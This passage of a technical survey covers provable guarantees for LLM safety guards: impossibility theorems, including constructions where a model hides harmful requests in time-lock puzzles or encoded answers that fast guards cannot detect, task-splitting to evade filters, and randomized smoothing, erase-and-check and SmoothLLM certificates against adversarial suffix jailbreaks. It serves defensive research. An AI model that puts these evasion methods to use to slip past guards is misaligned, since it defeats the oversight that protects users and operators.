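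Vassilev also gives a version for finite context windows, which has another problem. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of at most n bits can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But a checker should reject a false statement, and the theorem was supposed to provide a true one.

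One possible repair is to make "x is unacceptable" the unprovable statement. Something close to this holds for undecidable policies. Amer and colleagues prove that a guard for such a policy must let infinitely many forbidden outputs through if it never blocks a permitted one. Their result requires both an undecidable policy and a guard that never blocks permitted outputs, and NIST's wording includes neither condition. Vassilev's practical advice is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Experience is enough to make this advice reasonable, without the theorem.

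### Guards with less time than the model

In the results so far, the guard has unlimited time, so they need no assumption about which problems are hard to compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, ask what a guard can do when it has to be much faster than the model. Guards usually have to be, because one as large as the model would add too much cost and delay. They mention Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

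In the setting Ball and colleagues study, the guard sees the prompt before the model does. Its developers may query the model while they train the guard, but in operation the guard has no access to the model's weights. The guard must accept, with high probability, prompts from some source of harmless prompts, which rules out a guard that blocks everything. The source can be any language model whose prompts are varied enough.

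The main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the best-known proposal, from 1996, the solver starts with a number r and has to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where n is the product of two secret primes. This means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, squaring again, and so on t times. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut, which for an n of 2,048 bits needs only a few thousand multiplications however large t is. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, must do the t squarings one after another.

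Ball and colleagues prove that for any such source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no sufficiently fast guard can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Their construction hides the harmful request behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the guard does not. A fast guard that could tell the difference would be extracting information from the puzzle in less time than the assumption allows. The guard therefore blocks both kinds of prompt at similar rates, so it can block nearly all of the harmful ones only by blocking nearly all of the harmless ones too.

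The formal version of the theorem covers guards that run in time well below t^ε, where t is the time the model can spend and ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were 10^12, it would cover guards that take far fewer than a million steps. A guard a hundred times smaller than its model may fall outside this range. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs at least as many resources as capability. This goes beyond what they prove, because the theorem leaves open what guards with running times between t^ε and t can do.

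A second limitation is that the theorem establishes the existence of one specially built model. It behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all harmless prompts but has a mode in which it solves puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. In the 2025 preprint *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the same researchers call such behaviour contrived and deliberately pathological, but argue that an outside regulator who cannot inspect a model needs a guard that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair point about regulators, but a developer who wants to protect one known model is in a better position, because the theorem does not imply that this model has such a mode.

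Ball and colleagues prove several related results, each with its own assumption.

| What the guard does | Which guards fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles and one-way functions |
| Blocks prompts, while the attacker and the model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions |
| Blocks prompts, while the attacker knows a public key belonging to the model | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
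| Rewrites prompts | Efficient ones limited to a given class of edits | Watermarks that survive those edits |
| Blocks outputs | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Nobody has proved that one-way functions, public-key encryption or time-lock puzzles exist, although much of modern cryptography relies on the first two. The formal version of the main theorem relies on the 1996 time-lock puzzle. A large quantum computer could break that puzzle by finding its two primes, but cryptographers have since built other time-lock puzzles on a problem called Learning With Errors, which may withstand quantum computers.

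The result on outputs looks the most damaging because it covers guards with more computing power than the model, but it assumes that working out whether an output is harmful may take far longer than either the model or the guard has. Ball and colleagues construct the measure of harm along with the model, and they acknowledge that guarding outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem may be relevant to a complicated business plan with delayed consequences, but it has little bearing on plainly written instructions for a weapon, which a competent reader can recognize.

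### Answers that a recipient can decode or combine

A guard may also fail because the recipient has information that the guard lacks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made this argument in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They also applied Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs, and gave two arguments that don't depend on undecidability. Amer and colleagues later applied the theorem more generally.

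A model can write its answer in a code that the recipient can reverse, so that the harmful content appears only after decoding. Amer and colleagues point out that this works even for outputs of bounded length. An error-free lookup table can still exist for a fixed set of harmful strings, but here the set depends on what the recipient can decode, so a guard that doesn't know the code cannot know which strings to include.

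One response is to block any output that looks unusual, and Glukhov and colleagues proposed candidate checks for this. Ball and colleagues reply that such a check fails in the worst case, because their construction hides the content in text that is statistically almost the same as ordinary text. Their version also needs no shared secret, because the recipient can recover the content given enough time. Both versions require the model to encode its answer, so training could in principle prevent the encoding even where a guard cannot.

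The other argument is that a user can divide a harmful task into parts that are harmless by themselves, ask about each part separately, and combine the answers. Even a perfect certificate doesn't prevent this. Suppose F contains every complete set of instructions for some weapon, and a system satisfies the every-prompt claim with ε = 0. Each partial answer lies outside F, so giving it doesn't violate the guarantee, and the user may still end up with the instructions. The earlier bound for N attempts, 1 − (1 − ε)^N, is zero here and remains correct, because it bounds the chance that at least one of the N answers is in F.

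To cover combinations, F would have to contain sets of answers, and the guard would have to keep a record of what each user has already received. This would still fail if the user had several accounts or got some of the parts elsewhere. Putting every possible part into F would work, but many of the parts are ordinary facts of chemistry or engineering that other users need.

### Cost in bounded systems

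Real models have limited context windows and limited answers, so a guard can always decide a fixed policy in principle, but the time and memory required are an obstacle. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a lookup table for all answers of 1,000 tokens would have about 10^5107 entries. Programs with a time limit raise the same difficulty. A guard can check whether a program does harm on one given input within a trillion steps by running it in isolation for that long, which takes about as much computation as using it. If the input can be any string of 100 bytes, there are about 10^241 inputs to try.

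These figures are for brute force, and a cleverer method may need much less computation, as the proofs about software libraries show. Amer and colleagues say their results don't imply that an error-free guard for a particular bounded system would need a lot of computation. Ball and colleagues prove that certain guards would need more time than they are allowed, but their proof concerns a model built for the purpose and relies on unproved assumptions. For the models that people use, nobody has proved that an accurate guard needing little computation is impossible, and nobody has built one with a proof that it never fails on a policy about meaning.

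Developers can reduce the computation a guard needs by letting it err in one direction. A guard that must block all of F, but may also block other outputs, can use any test that every forbidden output fails, even if many permitted ones fail it too. No theorem in this section rules out such a guard for a bounded system with a fixed F. Its usefulness then depends on how often it rejects permitted outputs.

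## Randomized smoothing for text

A guard that correctly blocks a harmful prompt may let it through once an attacker changes two words. Randomized smoothing gives the edit claim, a guarantee that the guard's verdict stays the same for every prompt within a certified radius of a given one. The proof doesn't depend on how the underlying detector works, so it applies even to detectors that are large language models. But it must also hold for the worst detector that fits the measurements, which keeps the radii small.

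### Averaging over altered copies

Let f be a detector, a program that reads a text and returns a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The smoothed guard does not run f on the prompt x itself. It goes through four steps:

1. Make a random copy z of the prompt according to a fixed rule, the smoothing kernel. A masking kernel, for example, replaces each token with a blank with probability β, independently of the others.
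2. Run f on the copy.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results.
4. Block the prompt if the average reaches a threshold τ.

With infinitely many copies, the average would be

$$g(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, f(z),$$

where p(z | x) is the probability that the kernel turns x into z. Call its value p_A for some harmful prompt x, and suppose that an attacker changes d tokens of x to get x′. Some of the copies of x could equally be copies of x′, such as those in which the kernel has blanked out every changed token. The detector returns the same number for such a copy whichever prompt it came from, so g(x′) can fall only so far below p_A. The certificate is a lower bound on g(x′) that holds for every x′ within d edits of x. If this bound is at least τ, the guard blocks all of them.

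### The worst detector with a given average

To find the bound, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, treat the problem as one of packing a knapsack. They assume only that f returns values between 0 and 1 and averages p_A over copies of x. Among all functions f′ with these two properties, they look for the one with the lowest average over copies of x′:

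$$\min_{f'} \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z \mid x) = p_A.$$

Each possible copy z is an item with weight p(z | x). The task is to fill the knapsack to a total weight of exactly p_A while minimizing the sum of p(z | x′), and fractions of items are allowed. The solution is to take the items in increasing order of the ratio p(z | x′)/p(z | x). If a solution used an item with a higher ratio while some of an item with a lower ratio was left over, replacing a little of the first with an equal weight of the second would reduce the sum.

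Suppose, for example, that the copies fall into three groups, and that a copy of x lands in them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a copy of x′ with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If p_A is 0.8, the worst detector flags the whole first group and two thirds of the second. Its average on x′ is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so no detector that averages 0.8 on x can average less than 0.3 on x′.

The solution is a possible detector, so p_A alone cannot give a better bound. The bound never falls as p_A rises, so researchers can compute a lower confidence limit for p_A from a finite number of copies, use it in place of p_A, and get a certificate that holds with the same confidence.

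Applied to images, the method gives the bound that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. There the kernel adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and d is the straight-line distance between two images. The worst detector flags everything on one side of a plane, which gives

$$g(x') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Even a mediocre p_A of 0.6 gives a positive radius of about 0.25σ.

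### Masking and its ceiling

For the masking kernel, a short argument gives the bound. Let x and x′ differ in d positions. With probability β^d the kernel blanks out all d of them, and the remaining text is then the same for both prompts. Otherwise, the copy of x still shows at least one token that x′ does not have in that position, so x′ could never have produced this copy. Such copies have a total probability of 1 − β^d. Even if the detector flags every one of them, they contribute no more than 1 − β^d to p_A. The rest of p_A comes from copies that x′ produces with the same probability, and therefore

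$$g(x') \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

The worst-case detector here flags a text whenever one of the original words appears in an edited position. Such a detector is unrealistic, but the value of p_A does not rule it out. Chen and colleagues suggest also measuring the detector's averages at several reference prompts, which would exclude many of these unrealistic cases, but they do not yet have an efficient way to compute the resulting bound.

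In their main experiments β is 0.1 and τ is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The guard provably blocks every prompt within d replacements if

$$\beta^d \ge 1 - p_A + \tau.$$

If the detector flags 90% of the copies, the certified radius is zero. At 99% it is one token, at 99.9% two, and at 99.99% three. Each additional token requires the detector to miss a tenth as many copies.

Even a perfect detector soon reaches a limit. If p_A = 1, the condition becomes β^d ≥ τ, or

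$$d \le \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln \beta}.$$

The right-hand side is 4.3 for β = 0.1 and 7.2 for β = 0.25, so the certified radius cannot exceed four tokens in the first case or seven in the second. These limits do not depend on the length of the prompt, so they apply even to a book-length text with a harmful request on every page.

A larger β raises the maximum radius, to 94 tokens at β = 0.9, but the detector then receives only one token in ten. On short harmful requests, losing those tokens outweighs the benefit of a higher maximum. With Meta's Llama-3-8B as the detector, the average radius that Chen and colleagues measured fell from 1.82 tokens at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5 and 0.12 at β = 0.9.

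The same formula shows why they certify a detector rather than the model's answers. Let f be 1 if the model answers a copy harmlessly and 0 otherwise, and suppose it answers every copy of x harmlessly. At β = 0.25, the certificate guarantees a harmless answer after one edit with a probability of only 0.25, so the probability of a harmful answer, h(x′), could be as high as 0.75. After two edits, it could be as high as 0.94. A detector avoids this problem because its average only has to stay above a threshold, which can be very low.

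### What the low threshold costs

With τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the guard blocks a prompt if about one altered copy in 22,000 looks harmful. A detector that misjudged one in 10,000 copies of harmless prompts would be excellent by ordinary standards, but the smoothed guard built on it would block all of those prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore tell their detectors to call a request safe whenever its intent is unclear.

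They set the threshold using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary test questions, and made 100,000 altered copies of each. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, one can be 99% confident that its true rate of flagging altered copies of that prompt is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which they used as the threshold. They point out that, because they chose the threshold using these same prompts, the result does not establish how often the guard would block other harmless prompts. A safety guarantee also needs a false rejection rate measured on new requests, which the certificate lacks.

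Running the guard also takes a lot of compute. The certificate applies to the exact average g(x′), which a working service can only estimate by running the detector separately on each copy it draws. If an attacker's edits brought g(x′) down to just above the threshold, a service that draws 10,000 copies would see no flagged copy 63% of the time and let the prompt through. With 100,000 copies, it would still miss about 1% of such prompts.

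### Replacing tokens instead of masking them

The uniform kernel replaces a token, with probability β, by a random other token from the vocabulary. Each particular replacement has probability α = β/(|V| − 1). To apply the knapsack method, Chen and colleagues look only at the d edited positions and group the copies by i, the number of positions where the copy differs from x, and j, the number where it differs from x′. Every copy in a group has the same cost per unit of weight,

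$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\right)^{j-i},$$

so there are only a few groups to sort, however long the prompt is.

For the same p_A and β, the uniform kernel's certificate is at least as good as the masking kernel's if β is at most 1 − 1/|V|. Filling each blank with a random token and occasionally replacing a visible token turns a masked copy into a uniform one, without requiring knowledge of the prompt. Every detector for uniform copies therefore corresponds to a detector for masked copies with the same averages, so the worst case for the masking kernel is at least as bad as for the uniform kernel.

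If p_A is 1, the uniform kernel gives an unlimited radius. It can turn any prompt into any text, so a detector that flags every random copy of x flags every text. For any p_A below 1, the uniform bound converges to the masking bound as |V| goes to infinity, because a random replacement almost never matches the token that the attacker chose. A replaced token then gives as little information about the prompt as a blank does.

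Chen and colleagues use a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which is large enough to make the certificates from the uniform and masking kernels nearly identical. They do find a difference at β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.93754, where the uniform kernel has a radius of two and masking a radius of one, but masking would also reach two at p_A = 0.937546. Certifying a fifth edit at β = 0.1 would require p_A to be within about 10⁻⁹ of 1, whereas a million samples can establish a value of at most 0.999995.

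In practice, the two kernels give different values of p_A. Masking leaves blanks where text is missing, whereas with random replacement the detector has to infer which words are genuine. When GPT-4o repaired the altered copies before detection, the average certified radius was 2.76 tokens with masking and 1.42 with the uniform kernel.

### Deleting tokens

Masking and replacement preserve the length of a text, so their certificates cover only replaced tokens. Inserting a word at the start shifts every later token by one position, so the new text may differ from the old one at almost every position. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) handles this by deleting each token with probability p and closing the gaps. Its certificate covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions, because the random edits need not match the attacker's edits as long as nearby texts produce similar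 random copies.

Insertions are the simplest case. If the attacker adds r tokens, the kernel deletes all of them with probability p^r, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as the kernel's output on x. So g(x′) is at least p^r·p_A.

For replacements, the proof uses the longest common subsequence of x and x′, the longest string of tokens that both contain in the same order. A copy made up only of these tokens is equally likely to come from either text. With r replacements, the kernel produces such a copy with probability p^r. From here the argument is the same as for masking, and it gives

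$$g(x') \ge p_A - (1 - p^r).$$

Replacements are the worst case, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, because the bounds for pure insertions and pure deletions contain a compensating factor that the bound for replacements lacks. The inequality therefore holds for any mixture of r edits, and the certified radius is

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - p_A + \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

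This is the masking formula with p in place of β, but it covers the full edit distance. A better bound may exist, because Huang and colleagues found the exact worst case intractable to compute for edit distance.

They tested the method on malware detection, where the text is a program file and the tokens are its bytes. They used the usual threshold of 0.5, so the ceiling is ln 0.5/ln p. The table compares this ceiling with the median radius they measured on one of their two datasets. Without smoothing, the detector's accuracy was 98.9%.

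| Share of bytes deleted | Ceiling, in bytes | Median certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median radius is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so a better detector would hardly increase it. Only deleting more bytes can increase it substantially. This is feasible for program files because they contain so much redundant evidence that a detector can classify them from 1% of their bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the guard was both correct and certified against 128 edited bytes for 91% of the files. A radius of 137 bytes is still only about 0.06% of a typical file.

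Radii are smaller for ordinary text. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the certificate to classifiers with more than two classes, where the radius depends on the gap in probability between the two most probable classes. On five datasets of English text, the median radius was two words for news topics and film reviews, and six for spam and one of two collections of unreliable news. Here too, six is the maximum possible at the 90% deletion rate used. The median was eight words for the other news collection, whose articles average 385 words. Smoothing reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 92.1% on that collection and from 93.5% to 88.3% on film reviews, whose classification can depend on a single "not" that the kernel usually deletes.

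With a radius of eight words, the certificate for a typical article in that collection covers at least 10^54 different texts. The figure was about 10^47 with a masking kernel, which covers only replacements.

Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so a fixed deletion rate suits only texts of about average length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length, so that a long text keeps about as many tokens as one of average length. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate. *AdaptDel* therefore checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to a given radius. Compared with earlier methods, the mean radius rose by more than 50% on average, and the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

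*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) certifies classifiers against character edits without random copies. Huang and colleagues note that this approach works only for convolutional networks, an older architecture, and that its guarantees are much smaller.

### Certified radii for harmful requests

Requests to a chatbot are usually much shorter than news articles, and whether they are harmful may depend on two or three words. Chen and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The kernel altered each request, a model trained to restore corrupted text repaired the altered copy, and a language model judged the result safe or unsafe. The repair step counts as part of f, so the certificate covers it without further assumptions.

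The experiments used a million sampled copies of each request for each combination of detector and kernel, and took about two weeks in total on eight GPUs. The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately, not to all 50 together. With the uniform kernel and β = 0.1, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o, 1.54 for one based on Llama-3-8B, and 1.02 for one based on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. These radii cover only token replacements, not insertions or deletions.

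The results depend heavily on the low threshold. The table shows how the mean radius over three detectors changes as the threshold rises. The second column gives the largest radius any detector could reach at β = 0.1 with a million samples.

| Threshold τ | Largest possible radius | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
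| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the formula. After one edit the bound is p_A − 0.9, which reaches 0.1 only if p_A is 1. No finite sample can establish that, so an operator who wanted the guard to ignore a detector that errs on one copy in ten would have no certificate.

Chen and colleagues obtained larger radii by restricting the attacker. Their suffix setting assumes that the attacker leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, and the kernel alters only the rest of the prompt and some padding after it. For the Llama-3-8B detector at β = 0.25, the average radius was 6.41 tokens with the uniform kernel and 6.57 with masking, close to the maximum of seven. The radius counts replacements within the region the kernel alters, so it does not certify the detector against an attacker who appends six arbitrary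 tokens to an arbitrary prompt.

At β = 1 the radius in this setting is infinite, because the kernel destroys everything after the tenth token and the detector classifies the prompt by its first ten tokens alone. Later text cannot change the guard's decision, so the guard would also block a request whose later words make it harmless.

Other designs leave a different part of the input unchanged. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of the user's query but keeps the system prompt and the chat format intact. This suits a chat service in which users cannot change either.

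### Deterministic defences under attack

The certified radii are small, but defences without a proof can fail completely. Chen and colleagues also tested four defences that use no randomness on three open models. One rejects improbable text, and the others add examples, reminders or specially tuned text to the prompt. The attacker could add 20 tokens to each of the 50 requests. When the attacker prepared these tokens without access to the defence, Llama-3-8B still refused 98% to 100% of the requests, depending on the defence. Under white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model and the defence, the model refused none. Across all twelve combinations of model and defence, the white-box refusal rate was 0% in eleven and 2% in the other.

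The same white-box attack did much worse against the randomized defences. With masking or the uniform kernel, the three models still refused between 80% and 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the defences are strong, because randomness makes successful prompts harder to find without necessarily removing them. They also report that the search missed a short addition that made the masked detector accept a harmful request.

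A failed attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's robustness, whereas a certificate gives a lower limit. These limits are far apart for the smoothed guards, since the attack with 20 added tokens mostly fails but the proof covers about two replaced tokens, or six or seven in the suffix setting. The measurements also differ. The attack results are the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase, while the certificates concern how a detector classifies the prompt.

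### Edits and meaning

A larger radius is not always better, because a few edits can remove the harmful meaning of a request. Huang and colleagues give an example from sentiment analysis. "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ in one word, so a classifier with a certified radius of one must mislabel at least one of them.

Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a request harmless. If the certified radius is K or more, the guard must block some harmless texts, namely those in which harmless words have replaced the K tokens. A correct guard can therefore have a radius of at most K − 1. Chen and colleagues themselves estimated K for each of the 50 requests, and the average of K − 1 was 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is just below this estimated limit.

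With masking, a detector that respects meaning cannot exceed this limit. The kernel masks all K tokens with probability β^K, and the detector should then return 0. So p_A is at most 1 − β^K, and the formula gives a radius below K. A measured radius above the limit suggests that the detector is responding to something other than the request's meaning. One example is the average radius of 2.76 tokens with GPT-4o as the repair model. GPT-4o could reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the words that made it harmful were masked.

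For longer prompts, smoothing certifies fewer edits than it would take to remove the harmful meaning. To isolate the effect of length, Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times within one prompt, so that removing the harmful meaning takes correspondingly more edits. The table gives the average certified radii for the Llama-3-8B detector with masking.

| Copies of the request in the prompt | Radius at β = 0.1 | Radius at β = 0.25 | Estimated K − 1 |
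|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 14.60 |

The radii level off just below the ceilings of four and seven, while the number of edits a prompt can take without losing its meaning keeps growing. The repeated prompts are artificial, and a long natural prompt may state its harmful request only once. In that case K stays small, and a few edits are again enough to make the prompt harmless.

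Edit distance can also be large between texts with the same meaning, so a paraphrase can lie far outside any of these radii. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Chen and colleagues say their certificates do not cover the long, natural-sounding prompts that people write by hand to get past a model's safeguards.

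## Certified filters for added or altered text

Many attacks leave a harmful request intact and add text that makes the model answer it. Smoothing works poorly against long additions. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) notes that the masking bound shrinks exponentially with the length of an added ending. But if the original request is still in the prompt, a guard can check for it directly, and the guarantee then does not weaken with each added token.

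### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or harmless, and a maximum erase length d. Against a suffix, meaning text added at the end, it has three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest, then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to d.
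3. Block the prompt if the filter labels any of these d + 1 texts harmful.

To prove this, let P be a harmful request that the filter recognises, and let s be any suffix of at most d tokens. For the prompt P + s, one of the texts the procedure checks is the prompt without its last |s| tokens, which is P. The filter labels P harmful, so the procedure blocks P + s, whatever s contains. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 suffixes of 20 tokens, and the procedure covers all of them with 21 checks per prompt.

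The filter may also be random, for example a language model that samples its verdict. The procedure then blocks P + s with at least the probability that the filter labels P harmful. Averaged over a set or distribution H of harmful requests, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |s| \le d,$$

where 1 stands for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". The certified rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, and researchers can measure it without running any attack.

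Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on requests from AdvBench. Llama 2, instructed to act as a classifier, recognised 92% of 520 requests as harmful. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on 400 of the requests, recognised all of the remaining 120. The certified rates are therefore 92% and 100%, whatever the value of d. The 100% is exact for those 120 requests, but for new requests of the same kind, the result shows only that the rate is at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence.

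When the researchers attacked the DistilBERT filter directly, 12-token suffixes reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. Erase-and-check, using the same filter with d set to 12 or more, is certain to block every one of those prompts.

It is this strong because it blocks a prompt if even one of the shortened texts is flagged. Kumar and colleagues also considered taking a majority vote over the same texts, as in ordinary smoothing, and proved that this cannot certify suffixes longer than d/2. The attacker may control the verdict on every text that still contains part of the suffix, and with a longer suffix, too few texts are free of it to form a majority.

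The certificate covers only added text. If the attacker also replaces one word of the original request P, no erasure restores P, so the certified radius for replacements is zero, compared with about two tokens for the best smoothed detectors. The proof also assumes that the added text forms separate tokens. If the tokenizer merges the start of a suffix with the last word of P, erasing whole tokens may never leave exactly P. Erasing characters instead would solve this but require more checks.

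### Checks, time and false alarms

Kumar and colleagues extend the method to two broader threat models. In an insertion, the attacker adds one block of text anywhere in the request, and the procedure separately erases each possible block of up to d tokens. In an infusion, the attacker scatters up to d tokens across the request, and the procedure separately erases each possible set of up to d tokens. One of the erasures always removes exactly what the attacker added, so the proof and the certified rates stay the same, but the number of checks increases. The last column of the table gives that number for a 16-token request, about the average length in AdvBench, with 20 tokens added.

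| Threat model | Texts to check in a prompt of n tokens | n = 36, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | $d + 1$ | 21 |
| Insertion | $1 + nd - d(d-1)/2$ | 531 |
| Infusion | $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$ | about 55 billion |

If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd)^k.

With the DistilBERT filter on one GPU, infusion mode took 0.32 seconds per prompt for d = 2, 4.59 seconds for d = 4 and 28.11 seconds for d = 6. Insertion mode took only 0.30 seconds at d = 30, but it would take longer on longer prompts. The test prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so most had no long blocks to erase, and the time hardly rose after d = 10. For a document of 1,000 tokens, infusion mode with d = 6 would need about 1.4 × 10^15 checks.

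More checks also mean more false alarms, because one mistaken label is enough to block a prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, independently each time, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 531 checks would block 41%. Real errors are not independent, and training can reduce them. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to label shortened versions of harmless prompts as harmless. Erase-and-check then blocked two of 120 harmless test prompts in insertion mode at d = 30, and one in infusion mode at d = 6.

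Llama 2 had no such training. It still passed 97% of harmless prompts in suffix mode at d = 20, but its accuracy fell faster in insertion mode, and the researchers stopped at d = 12.

These false alarm rates come from easy cases. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, on subjects such as solar energy and Halloween traditions. Questions from a crime novelist would be a harder test. Some false alarms are also unavoidable. If a user quotes a harmful request and then asks, in fewer than d tokens, how to report the sender, the guard must block the message whenever the filter flags the quotation.

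An operator can save time by checking only some of the shortened texts. When the guard checked a random 30% of them in suffix mode, it still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts. This faster version has no certificate, because it may skip the one text that equals P.

### Requests the filter does not recognise

If the filter labels the plain request P harmless, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero for P, so the certificate is vacuous and allows the guard to pass P with or without a suffix. Erase-and-check blocks a prompt exactly when the filter flags one of its shortened forms. It extends the filter's labels to longer texts but can't make those labels more accurate.

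The guarantee for a request P therefore does not extend to a reworded version P′, which is covered only if the filter recognises P′ itself. In the earlier classification, the certificate combines a claim about every suffix with a distribution claim about requests. The 92% is an average over AdvBench, and attackers can choose requests from the other 8%.

A random filter is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If it recognised a particular request 92% of the time, then under the certificate an attacker could have up to an 81% chance of getting that request through at least once in 20 attempts.

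*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check and other defences on six open-weight models, using 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources. These prompts are fluent text whose harm comes from their overall meaning, so erasing part of one does not expose a plain request. The attack success rate was identical at every erase length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover such prompts.

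### SmoothLLM's assumption

Another early guarantee, from *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), relies on the assumption that the suffixes produced by automated attacks are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could bring its success rate below 1%. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly replaces a share q of the characters in each copy, and has the model answer every copy. A judge labels the answers, and the system returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority.

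To prove something about this vote, Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Let θ be the probability that a random copy fails to produce a harmful answer. For a k-unstable suffix, θ is the probability that the random changes alter at least k suffix characters, which follows from counting. The probability that the system gives a harmless answer is then

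$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\theta^{t}(1-\theta)^{N-t}.$$

Erase-and-check assumes only where the added text can be and how long it is. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the added text stops working when it is altered, and only the attacker can decide whether that is true. Robey and colleagues describe this assumption as "simplifying".

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. For one automated attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k random character changes closely followed

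$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

The rate drops quickly but levels off at 1.3%, whereas k-instability requires it to reach zero. For changes to one continuous block of characters, the fitted curve was 0.165 e^(−0.112k) + 0.043, which falls more slowly and levels off at 4.3%.

They therefore propose a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose the defence selects M characters of the prompt at random, and let X be the number of them that lie in the suffix. Then

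$$\theta \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(X \ge k).$$

If the prompt has L characters and the suffix accounts for a of them, counting gives

$$\Pr(X = i) = \binom{a}{i}\binom{L-a}{M-i}\Big/\binom{L}{M}.$$

The bound is slightly too high because it counts every selected character as changed, although the random replacement is sometimes the same as the original. Robey and colleagues correct for this.

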